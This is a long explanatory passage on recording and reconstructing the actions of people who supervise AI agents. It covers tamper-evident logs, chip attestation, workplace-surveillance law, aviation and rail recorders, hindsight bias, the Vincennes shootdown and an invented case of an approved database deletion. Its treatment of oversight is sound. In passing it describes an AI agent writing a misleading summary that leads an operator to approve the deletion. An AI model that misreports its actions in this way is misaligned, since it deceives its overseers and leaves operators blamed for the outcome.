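When someone reports an incident, the company has to stop automatically deleting all related records, including those on other suppliers' servers. It should also log its routine deletions. Otherwise a gap left by scheduled deletion will look the same as one that somebody made on purpose.

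### Matching the clocks

A session may leave records on a laptop, a phone and several servers, whose clocks will differ slightly. An error of half a second can reverse the apparent order of a warning and a click.

A computer can estimate its clock's error by querying a time server. Suppose a laptop sends a request when its clock reads 10.00 seconds and receives the reply at 10.10. The server's timestamp on the reply is 9.75. If the request and reply took equally long to travel, the laptop's clock read 10.05 when the server replied, so it is 0.30 seconds fast. This estimate can be wrong by at most half the round trip, or 0.05 seconds. The log should store the original time along with the correction, because a program that rewrites timestamps without recording the change can introduce new errors.

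Each device should also number its entries, since a clock can jump backwards when the computer corrects it. Response times are more reliable if the same device records the start and the end. The laptop recorded both for Operator 12's two seconds, so its clock error cancels out.

Investigators can also check whether two logs' clocks agree by comparing events that appear in both, as the French investigators did with the alarms on Air France 447. For example, a phone cannot display a message before the server sends it. If the logged display time is 0.4 seconds earlier than the logged sending time, the clocks disagree by at least 0.4 seconds.

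### Making changes detectable

Software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file or log entry. Changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint. In a chained log, each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone edits entry 5531, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in entry 5532.

Even with the chain, a company that controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints. The company can make such edits detectable by sending the newest fingerprint to an outsider every hour. Changing anything older than the last delivery would then leave a mismatch with the outsider's copy, and the outsider learns nothing about the log's contents. If the chain holds only the fingerprint of each video, the company can delete the video on schedule without breaking the chain.

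None of this helps if an entry was false when the software wrote it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares a signed agent log to a logbook that the crew writes themselves: "the witness is also the suspect." The paper proposes adding something closer to a sealed flight recorder:

1. As the computer starts, a security chip stores fingerprints of the software that loads, ideally including the AI model.
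2. When the agent completes an action, an independent checker sends the computer a new random number.
3. The chip signs a statement that combines the software fingerprints, the random number and a fingerprint of the outcome.
4. The checker compares the software fingerprints with those of the version that the company says it runs.

The random number prevents the company from reusing an old statement. Sokolov tested the idea with an emulated chip, an invented action record and a stand-in for the model's fingerprint. The checker accepted the genuine case, flagged a swapped model, and rejected an old statement and a forged outcome. The test shows that the steps work together, but not how well a real chip would resist an attack. People would also have to trust the chip's maker and the checker.

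A larger limit for operator records is that genuine software can write false entries. At Lepton, even if a chip had confirmed that the approved version of Horizon was running, the entry would still have attributed Horizon's own reversal to the subpostmaster. The chip also could not confirm what an operator's monitor displayed.

### Who holds the log

A company that holds the only log also decides what to record, how long to keep it and which parts to disclose. It may do this honestly and still be wrong. The former subpostmaster's own report exposed the gap in Fujitsu's data at Apex Corner, but the three patients in the Cigna case had no evidence of their own to challenge the company's records.

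Outside records can also count against an operator, as the streaming companies' data did after the Uber crash. Most office work leaves no independent record, so the company has to create one. It could send operators a copy of each high-stakes approval when they give it, including the request as displayed and the fingerprint of the log entry. If the contents are too confidential to leave the company, it could send only the fingerprint, which the operator could later use to check that the entry had not changed.

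## Privacy and surveillance: the objections and the safeguards

A copy of the record helps operators challenge a false log, but their employer can still use an accurate log against them. Questions, approval times and gaze data show how much an operator knows and how closely they pay attention. An investigator wants that information to explain a mistake, but a manager may want it to decide whom to dismiss. Pilots and train crews have argued over such recordings for decades, and the rules for the two groups are now very different.

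### Recording what people don't know

A company that wants to find out what operators misunderstand has to collect evidence of what they don't know. An operator who asks a coding agent "what does this command do?" has admitted in writing that they are supervising something they don't understand. A manager could rank staff by how often they ask such questions, which would give the operators with the most to learn the most reason not to ask. This fear is reasonable, because Waymo immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes.

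Pilots make this objection from experience. In *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004), the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, says that when regulators proposed cockpit voice recorders in 1963, it asked them to restrict the recordings to accident investigation and prohibit their publication. By its account, the final rule stopped the FAA from using recordings to penalise pilots, but not employers. In 1988, a Delta jet crashed on take-off at Dallas-Fort Worth, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. A television news programme later played the cockpit recording, according to Fox News' *Pilots say they oppose cockpit cameras*.

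Congress tightened the law in 1990, and ALPA credits the change with keeping recordings of domestic accidents off the air. But people suing over a crash could still obtain a recording if they showed they needed it for a fair trial. Only some pilots had contracts that kept recordings out of disciplinary cases.

The union also argues that investigators don't need cameras. Its safety chairman, John Cox, told a hearing in 2004 that his staff had looked for an unsolved US airline accident from the previous 20 years and found none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators can establish the cause of an accident without learning why the crew acted as they did, as happened with Air France 447.

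Video has helped in some cases. Reuters' *Air India crash rekindles debate over cockpit video recorders* (2025) reports that Australian investigators called it "invaluable" in explaining why a helicopter broke up in mid-air in 2023. The footage showed the pilot, who died, using a mobile phone, eating and drinking. Such footage is useful evidence, but pilots fear that it will reach the public. Cox told Reuters that he could see an argument for cameras if confidentiality were certain around the world, but the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, doubts that it ever could be.

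The argument over cockpit cameras resumed at the end of September 2026, after a pilot attacked a colleague on a flydubai flight. El Financiero's *¿Deberían los aviones tener cámaras en la cabina?* (2026) reports that the aircraft lost more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds, and that safety bodies and pilots' unions still disagree about cameras. A camera might well help investigators explain an assault, but to explain a misreading they mostly need to know what the instruments displayed and what the crew did with the controls.

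### The cockpit settlement

The international rule on interface recordings is based on that distinction. The 2017 proposal behind it called for images of displays and switches but not of the pilots' movements, according to Avionics. Singapore's version, from CAAS, requires any image sensor used for these recordings to leave out the heads and shoulders of seated crew members.

Aircraft that received their first individual airworthiness certificate in 2023 or later, even if their design is older, must also have an erase function for voice and image recordings. After the crew activate it, the recording can't be retrieved by normal replay or copying, but accident investigators can still recover it with specialised techniques. The installation must prevent the crew from activating the function in flight.

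The two sides are therefore closer than their public statements suggest. ALPA told Runway Girl Network that it would prefer more and better data to video, which it considers open to misinterpretation. The FAA said in March 2020 that it was not considering mandatory cameras but would consider requiring new aircraft to record displays and switches.

A company could apply the same principle to AI operators by recording the AI tool and its controls without using a webcam. But a computer screen shows more personal information than an instrument panel. A screenshot of the whole screen, taken to show whether another program covered a warning, may also capture a message to the operator's doctor. The recorder could black out the contents of the other program's window but store its position and size, so an investigator could still tell that something covered the warning.

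Leaving out the operator's face does little to answer the original objection, because the typed questions still reveal what the operator didn't know. Protection has to come mainly from limits on who can read the log and how they may use it.

### Cameras in US locomotives

The federal rule *Locomotive image and audio recording devices* (eCFR) requires American passenger railroads to film locomotive crews. An inward-facing camera must cover every part of the cab where a crew member would normally be, except the toilet compartment, and record at least five frames a second. Every lead locomotive in intercity or commuter passenger service needs a compliant system by 12 October 2027.

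| | Cockpit interface recordings, Singapore | Passenger locomotive cameras, United States |
|---|---|---|
| View of the crew | Leaves out heads and shoulders | Covers the crew and the controls |
| Routine replay | The crew can block it for voice and image recordings | The railroad can use recordings for tests and rule violations |
| Main expected benefit | Better accident investigation | Safer behaviour by the crew, along with better investigation |

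The last row accounts for much of the difference. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023) gives the agency's reasoning and its replies to the unions. The agency expected most of the reduction in risk to come from crews behaving better because a supervisor might be watching. The locomotive engineers' union, BLET, objected to "constant surveillance" and predicted that crews would put performing for the camera ahead of reacting to events, and that resentment and distrust would follow.

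The agency answered that crews have no expectation of privacy in a cab, and that railroads had used cameras for years without any observable harm to passenger train safety. The safety record is weak evidence because nobody seems to have measured the harm systematically. The evidence of benefit is no better, since the agency searched the literature for an effectiveness rate and could not settle on one.

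Two restrictions make it harder to use the cameras to target individuals. A passenger railroad that uses recordings to test whether employees follow the rules must choose the employees at random and complete the test within 72 hours of the end of the shift. Another union, SMART, welcomed the random selection because it would prevent a vindictive supervisor from tracking someone they disliked.

But railroads may also use recordings to investigate suspected rule violations, and those recordings don't have to be chosen at random. Congress prohibited using recordings for retaliation. SMART argued that this ruled out punishing violations discovered on camera, but the Federal Railroad Administration disagreed. A supervisor with a grudge may therefore need only a plausible suspicion to review an employee's recordings.

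The agency also described a freight engineer who covered the cameras in his cab but missed one on the ceiling, which recorded him apparently playing a game while driving. The footage supports the case for cameras, but the incident also shows that people who distrust a recorder, or have something to hide, will try to get around it. Someone operating an AI system can avoid being recorded more easily, for example by asking a question on a personal phone.

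### Whether monitoring harms the work

The worry about performance has a large research literature. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined 70 samples of workers in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (2022). They found these average correlations with monitoring:

| Outcome | Correlation |
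|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

Monitoring had essentially no average effect on performance and a small effect on stress. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would put about 54 percent of the monitored workers above the median stress level, compared with 46 percent of the others. Daniel Ravid and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 94 samples in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023), but the two analyses share many studies, so neither independently confirms the other.

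Monitoring may help some people and hinder others even when its average effect is near zero. In a 1995 experiment by John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb, monitoring made skilled people faster at entering data and less skilled people slower. If the same holds for supervising AI systems, recording could harm new operators most, and they are probably also the most likely to misread the system.

Most of this research concerns monitoring that employers use to judge performance. A log that stays sealed unless there is an incident may cause less stress, but the evidence is mixed. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, but that stress rose whatever form the monitoring took.

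If logging led operators to ask fewer questions, the log would lose some of its best evidence, which would be worse than a small rise in stress. Susan Ashford and Gregory Northcraft found in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize* (1992) that people asked for less feedback on their work when others were watching. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Neither study involved AI operators, and fear of the government may differ from fear of a manager, but both suggest that operators might ask fewer questions if they knew they were being logged.

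People who are watched may also hide what they do well. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein had curtains put up around some production lines at a Chinese phone factory. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 percent, partly because the workers could use and improve methods they had been hiding from managers. An operator who knows the log counts opened panels could similarly open every panel without reading it, and would then look more careful in the log than they had been.

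A company can easily check whether recording what operators understood discourages them from asking questions. Its action log already contains the questions operators type, so the company can introduce the new recording in half its teams and compare the number of questions for a month. If questions fall by a fifth in the recorded teams and stay level in the others, the recording is probably suppressing them.

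### The moral crumple zone

Even a confidential log can be unfair to the operator. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can blame an operator for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator had little control over. Elish compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

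Fuller records could make this worse, because they cover the operator in far more detail than anyone else. The log may show to a tenth of a second how long an operator took to approve a request, while nobody recorded the meeting at which a manager doubled the number of requests per shift. The operator's mistake is then much easier to prove than the manager's contribution to it.

Within days of the Uber crash in Tempe, the police released video from inside the car, so the public saw the operator looking down long before the NTSB reported on the company's failings. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator the following year, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB had found her inattentive but had also criticised how Uber assessed risk and supervised its operators. Without the video and streaming records,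 the case against her would have been much weaker.

Video can also mislead. ALPA gives the example of USAir Flight 427, which crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. Investigators eventually attributed the crash to a rudder that moved the wrong way. Cox argued that a picture of the pilot's foot on the pedal might not have shown whether the foot was pushing the pedal or being pushed by it. Investigators who relied on the picture could have blamed the pilot and left the fault in place.

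But interface records can also clear an operator. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which Elish discusses, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought the valve had closed because a lamp on the control panel had gone out, but the lamp showed only whether the system was signalling the valve to open. Someone who knew that the valve was open, but not that the lamp was out, would have found the operators' behaviour baffling. At the Lepton post office, Fujitsu's more detailed records supported the subpostmaster, although the usual data implicated him.

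How logging affects blame depends largely on which records the company keeps. On their own, approval times and gaze data mostly provide evidence against the operator. The display record could show instead that the text was misleading or that the warning never appeared. A company that stores any measure of an operator's behaviour should therefore also store what was on the screen at that moment and the workload, targets and staffing that management had set.

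### Patients, customers and the courts

An operator's screen often contains information about people who have no part in the dispute. A nurse who supervises an AI system that sorts test results may have 20 patients' names in view. These patients gain little from the log and probably don't know it exists, but they would suffer if it leaked. A recorder that takes a screenshot every four seconds would save 7,200 images in an eight-hour shift.

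Replacing names with codes is better than blacking them out. If the log reads "Patient A" and "Patient B", an investigator can still tell that a nurse opened one patient's file and acted on the other's. But the codes would hide one important explanation for the mistake, that the two patients had similar surnames, so someone has to keep a separate, more tightly controlled list linking codes to names.

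Encryption and access rules don't prevent a court from demanding the records. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. This included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The users were not parties to the case. The order did not cover Enterprise customers or customers with zero-retention agreements.

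OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order. In September 2025, the duty to keep new conversations ended. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, which was unrelated to why most users had typed their questions.

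A court could order a company to disclose its operator logs, even if the company had promised to use them only for safety investigations. The Federal Railroad Administration notes that a civil court may require a railroad to disclose cab recordings despite the rule's list of permitted uses. The only records a company cannot be made to produce are those it never made or had properly deleted before the dispute. This favours short buffers and narrow recording, although both make it less likely that the company will have evidence that would clear an operator.

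### The law on recording people at work

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a log about identifiable operators whether or not the AI system is high-risk. The employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, may collect only the data that purpose requires, and must delete the data once the purpose no longer justifies keeping it. Consent is seldom a sound basis because employees can rarely refuse an employer freely. Most companies would have to rely on a legitimate interest and show that the operators' interests do not outweigh it.

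Employers must also tell operators what they record, why, and how long they keep it. Operators can request a copy of their own data, though the employer may have to remove information about other people. Employers usually have to assess the risks in writing before they monitor staff systematically.

In December 2024, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff. The company's software took regular screenshots and counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity as time not worked. A log that captured the AI tool only around approvals and alerts would be easier to defend, particularly if the employer did not use it to measure working time.

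The AI Act adds a ban, in force since February 2025, on using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The ban doesn't cover a camera that detects a drowsy driver, because fatigue counts as a physical state. Software that labels an operator "surprised" from their facial expression would need the safety exception, which the Commission interprets narrowly. An investigator may still infer surprise from a typed question such as "where did backups go?", because that inference relies on the wording rather than on biometric data.

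If a company used an AI system to evaluate operators' performance from the log, that system would itself be high-risk under the Act, and the company would need to oversee and log it too.

German employers with a works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees, also need its agreement. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this as any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so a log of operators' questions and approvals would almost certainly qualify. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

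Two German cases show the difference that recording makes. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they typed. In 2017, the Federal Labour Court refused to accept evidence from software that had logged an employee's every keystroke and taken regular screenshots, because the employer had no specific suspicion of serious wrongdoing beforehand. An employer that records everything in case it proves useful may therefore be unable to use the recordings, even when they reveal misconduct.

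### Safeguards and how they fail

The cockpit erase function suggests a practical design, in which ordinary staff cannot replay a recording but investigators can. An AI company could achieve something similar with encryption:

1. The recorder encrypts each shift's records as it saves them.
2. The company's safety team holds one key, and a works council, union or outside body holds another. Opening a record requires both.
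3. After an incident, the two keyholders agree which minutes to open and for what purpose.
4. The system logs each opening and notifies the operator.

The company needs the other measures in the table as well, because each of them can fail.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose limit | Managers using incident records to rank staff | The wording is too broad, such as "safety and quality", or a court orders disclosure |
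| No webcam, and other programs blacked out | Pictures of the operator or private messages reaching other people | Typed text still reveals the operator's mistakes, and a colleague can film the room with a phone |
| Sealed access with two keys | Casual browsing by managers | The second keyholder approves every request, or an administrator keeps an unencrypted backup |
| No use in discipline | Operators avoiding questions out of fear | The employer finds the same mistake in the action log and punishes it from there |
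| Scheduled deletion | Managers searching old records for faults | A lawsuit suspends deletion, copies survive elsewhere, or the company deletes evidence that would have cleared the operator |
| Operators' access to their own records | The company presenting only the clips that support its case | The replay alters the operator's memory before anyone takes a first account |

IFALPA's *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023) points out that most countries apply the international confidentiality rules only to recordings from installed equipment, so a video from a pilot's phone or tablet may have no protection. IFALPA wants the rules to cover cockpit recordings made on any device. A company's policy should likewise cover exported clips, screenshots and transcripts as well as the original log.

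A ban on using the logs to discipline operators will probably do the most to keep them asking questions. Aviation regulators rely on similar incentives. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an order the FAA issued in October 2026 to encourage voluntary reporting by protecting certain safety information that industry groups share.

The ban is hard to make absolute, because few employers would agree to ignore a recording of deliberate sabotage. But if an exception for sabotage also covers "recklessness", a manager could apply it to almost any approval that took two seconds. A safer rule would limit the exception to intentional harm, let people outside the operator's chain of command decide when it applies, and require some evidence of intent besides how quickly the operator clicked.

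## Reconstructing a misreading from the log, step by step

People who open a sealed log after an accident know how it ended, which the operator did not know at the time. This can distort how they read the log. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in a 1975 experiment. He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. People told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those not told the outcome.

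Fischhoff then asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates still shifted. So an investigator can't eliminate hindsight bias by deciding to ignore the outcome. The procedure has to limit it.

### Why the action made sense at the time

In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), the human factors researcher Sidney Dekker describes how hindsight gets into an investigation. One of his examples is the American Airlines jet that flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Investigators concluded that the crew had been in a hurry, citing remarks spread over more than half an hour of the flight. Dekker objects that each remark had its own context, and that the investigators supplied the "hurry" that connected them.

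The aircraft's manufacturer also listed the instruments that would have revealed the jet's turn towards the mountains. The list shows that the information was available in the cockpit. Dekker distinguishes available information from what the pilots could have observed, given their other tasks and what they expected to see. A screen recording, too, shows only what information was available to the operator.

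It is also easy to mistake a missed opportunity for an explanation. Operator 12, who approved the deletion of the backups, could have opened the folder list. Opening it would probably have prevented the deletion, but that doesn't explain why the operator left it closed.

Dekker advises investigators to ask why the action made sense to the person at the time. This question rests on what he calls local rationality, the principle that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited attention. The principle is a good corrective to blame, but investigators can't use it alone to choose between explanations. For example, someone might approve a deletion because they think the files are worthless, or because they know the files are valuable but think a copy exists. The principle also doesn't apply when someone presses the wrong button by accident.

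### The procedure

The steps below combine Dekker's method with the kinds of records described earlier.

1. **Preserve the records.** Stop automatic deletion, copy the originals, and note everyone who handles them. Take the operator's first account before anyone shows them a replay.
2. **Align the clocks.** Match events that appear in more than one log, and write down the error that remains.
3. **Set the machine's state, the display and the operator's actions side by side.** Use the ordinary language of the job. "Pressed Approve two seconds after the request appeared" belongs on the timeline, but "failed to check" does not.
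4. **Restore the view from the operator's seat.** Replay the session at normal speed and at the original window size, without stopping at the line that turned out to matter. Add the other tasks, targets and interruptions the operator was dealing with.
5. **List rival beliefs.** Include at least one explanation in which the operator understood the system correctly, and one in which they did not mean to act or somebody else acted.
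6. **Test each belief against every record.** Look especially for records that the favoured explanation does not fit.
7. **State the conclusion with its uncertainty.** Name the evidence it depends on most, and what new evidence would change it.

Dekker suggests dividing a long timeline into episodes wherever the operator's behaviour or the machine's state changes. The investigator also has to choose where the story begins and explain why. Starting with the click on "approve" makes the operator look like the cause of the problem. The same records give a different impression if the story begins when the agent wrote its misleading summary.

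Psychological terms such as "complacency" should come last, each linked to its evidence so that others can check the reasoning. Even then, Dekker considers any reconstruction "a fictional story" that new evidence may change. He does not attach probabilities to explanations, so the numerical test in the worked case below goes beyond his method.

### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew thought the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's recorded data with the crew's testimony.

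The Navy preserved the recordings well. A courier took the ship's data tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, which signed for them three days after the shootdown. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators then combined the data, testimony and written logs into one timeline. They underlined the events that came from the tapes, so a reader can tell which entries depend on someone's memory.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's system | What crew members recalled |
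|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 20 | 10,000 feet | One operator recalled the altitude decreasing |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | One operator recalled hearing that the plane had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10, when the first missile left | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet (one operator), 10,000 feet and declining (another) |

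The plane climbed throughout. Tapes from a second ship, the USS Sides, would have been a useful check, but none were available. Testimony from the ship's crew did support the climb.

#### How the airliner became an F-14

The console data were most useful in explaining the mistaken identification. Aircraft answer a ship's radio signals with identification codes. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent only Mode III, but the ship's identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

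The tapes showed that the operator had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection symbol followed the plane across the screen, but the equipment stayed set to receive replies from the area around the airport, because that setting had to be moved by hand. A military aircraft on the ground could therefore have sent a code that appeared to come from the airliner. The weather that day also carried radio signals unusually far.

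This is a convincing account of how a competent operator could have made the mistake. He had also looked at the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The tapes did not show which aircraft sent the code, and the ship's main system never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. But two other operators remembered seeing the F-14 code, one of them on his own readout. They may have heard the supervisor's announcement and later remembered it as something they had seen.

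#### Why the crew reported a descent

The wrong altitude is much harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, who relayed information about aircraft to the team, testified that he had reported the plane descending. The recorded data indicated that his console would have displayed a rising altitude. Three colleagues supported him, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. The timeline's listed sources include no recording of the crew's internal voice circuits, so investigators had to rely on the crew's memory of who said what. For Air France 447, investigators had recordings of the crew's speech but lacked much of the display data.

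Investigators asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help. Their explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what they expect. This is plausible, since the coordinator was convinced the plane was an F-14. But the main evidence of distortion is the wrong report the distortion is supposed to explain, which is the circularity Flach criticised.

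*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) defends a different explanation from the ship's captain, Will Rogers. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner 4474. The USS Sides reported the same plane as 4131, and the Vincennes's computer adopted that number without alerting anyone. The number 4474 then went to an American attack plane descending over the Gulf of Oman. By this account, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the old number, and the screen displayed the wrong aircraft.

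| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Stress and expectation | The crew already believed the plane was an F-14, and the ship was in combat | Why the identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445 knots, when the airliner never exceeded 385 |
| The coordinator read out ranges as altitudes | The range fell steadily from 15 to 9 miles, and those numbers could pass for thousands of feet | The same 445 knots |
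| A query returned the American plane | An operator selected 4474 for five seconds, and it was flying at 448 knots | That operator was at another console, and the system dropped 4474 forty seconds later, probably before the coordinator's reports |
| The crew remembered the plane falling after the missiles hit | One operator recalled 7,800 feet at six miles, which matches the plane's position 33 seconds after impact | Any report of a descent before the launch |

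Each explanation may account for part of the testimony. Fogarty's team concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But Rogers's explanation depends on 4474, so this check did not test it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, presents the track-number account as fact and also endorses Fogarty's investigation as accurate. Both Fogarty's conclusion and Cox's account are more confident than the evidence supports.

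The tapes also lacked data from the display system that the captain and his closest advisers used, so nobody could determine what they had done at their consoles. This gap weakens one of the Navy's own criticisms. General George Crist wrote that the captain's chief air-defence adviser could have glanced at his readout and seen the altitude increasing. But the readout gave details of whichever aircraft its user had selected, and investigators could not tell from the data which one that was. Crist issued a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense later ordered withdrawn.

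When parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed. But the large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude. The smaller readouts gave it as a number, so an operator had to compare successive values to tell whether a plane was climbing. Crowe suggested having the large screens display "ascending" or "descending", which would help under any of the four explanations.

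### An invented case: the wrong database

The Vincennes investigators weighed the explanations in words. Numbers can make such a comparison easier to check, as long as everyone can see where they came from. The following case and its figures are invented.

An AI agent asks an operator to approve the deletion of a database. The request gives the database's code name, and the label "production", meaning the live version that customers use, is further down the page. The operator approves, and the live database disappears. There are two explanations:

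- **A:** the operator thought the request concerned the test copy.
- **B:** the operator knew it was the live database and accepted the risk.

The investigator estimates how likely each record would be if A were true and if B were true. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the record supports A over B.

| Record | Chance if A is true | Chance if B is true | Ratio |
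|---|---|---|---|
| The label never scrolled into view | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| The operator approved within two seconds | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| The operator later asked, "is the test copy done?" | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 |

The ratios multiply to 112.5, so if A and B start out equally likely, the odds are 112.5 to 1 in favour of A, or about 99 percent. Without the question, the odds are 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent. An action log with only the command, the approval and the deletion would look the same under both explanations, so A would stay at 50 percent.

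#### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, under each explanation, one record does not make another more likely. The first two records probably fail this condition, because someone who approves within two seconds has little time to scroll. An investigator who already knows the label stayed out of view therefore learns less from the fast approval.

Suppose 65 percent of operators who never scroll approve within two seconds, whichever explanation is true. Then the approval time adds no evidence once the investigator has counted the missing label. Its likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1, and without the question, the probability of A falls from 82 to 75 percent.

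Repeated statements cause the same problem. If the operator asks about the test copy three times, the investigator can't multiply by 25 three times, because all three questions may come from one belief. The crew members who remembered a descending airliner may also have been repeating one person's report.

#### How far to trust the inputs

The figure of 0.02 matters most and is the hardest to estimate. A company could estimate it from sessions in which operators had correctly named the live database just before approving a deletion. If 4 of 200 such operators later asked a question like this one, the true rate would probably be between 0.5 and 5 percent. A's probability would then range from about 98 to nearly 100 percent, so this uncertainty makes little difference.

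A wrong assumption could matter much more. Suppose the operator had also told the agent that morning to create a test copy of something else. The question would then be natural under B as well, with a probability of perhaps 0.4 instead of 0.02, and the probability of A would fall to about 85 percent. Checking the morning's instructions is therefore more useful than refining the estimate of 0.02.

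The starting odds are also a judgement. If earlier cases suggested that B was nine times as likely as A, the same three records would raise the probability of A to about 93 percent. Without the question, it would reach only 33 percent. It helps to have two people write down their starting odds and ratios separately, ideally before they see the records, since hindsight can affect these estimates too.

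The 99 percent figure also holds only if A and B are the only possibilities. The operator may have meant to press "refuse", or another program may have clicked the button. A careful conclusion might read: "The operator probably thought the request concerned the test copy. We base this mainly on the later question, and we found no other copying job that would explain it."

### Staged accidents and the ethical black box

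After a real accident, investigators seldom learn whether their reconstruction was right. After a staged one, they can check at least part of it, because the organisers know what they arranged. Robotics researchers have used this approach to test a recorder called the ethical black box. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the recorder is meant to store a robot's internal states, including its ethical reasoning, so that investigators can find out why the robot made a wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for the recorder that covers sensor data, movements and control decisions.

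*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of a series of trials by a team that also included Marina Jirotka. In February 2024, volunteers acted out an accident in a mock warehouse in Bristol. One of them, playing a worker called Paul, wore a powered exoskeleton that helps its user lift things. Two volunteer investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what kind of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and examined the recorder's data.

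The investigators found that there had been two accidents. In the first, Paul argued with a colleague called Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Mike said that Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which supported Paul's account. But a fault had stopped it from storing data from the muscle sensors, so the investigators had low confidence in this finding. The recorder also took only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove.

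Later, Paul was lifting boxes alone when one fell on his face. His manager suspected he was upset and had moved wrongly, while Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding. The recorder's values all went to zero when the box fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected the power as part of the plan.

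So the recorder settled a dispute about the machine that testimony alone had not resolved. It was less help with what had happened between the two men. It recorded nothing about what Paul expected the exoskeleton to do, and nothing from the tablet Mike used to check where each box belonged. If Paul had put a box on the wrong shelf because Mike misread the tablet, the investigators would have had only the two men's accounts.

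A single trial with two investigators can't show how often such reconstructions succeed, but an AI company could cheaply run many. It could give some volunteers a request with a misleading label and others a clear one, ask each what they thought they were approving, and hide the answers from the investigators, who would then try to infer them from the logs. If the investigators were right in only 70 percent of the cases where they claimed 90 percent confidence, the company would know to discount their conclusions after a real accident.

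### Letting a model read the log

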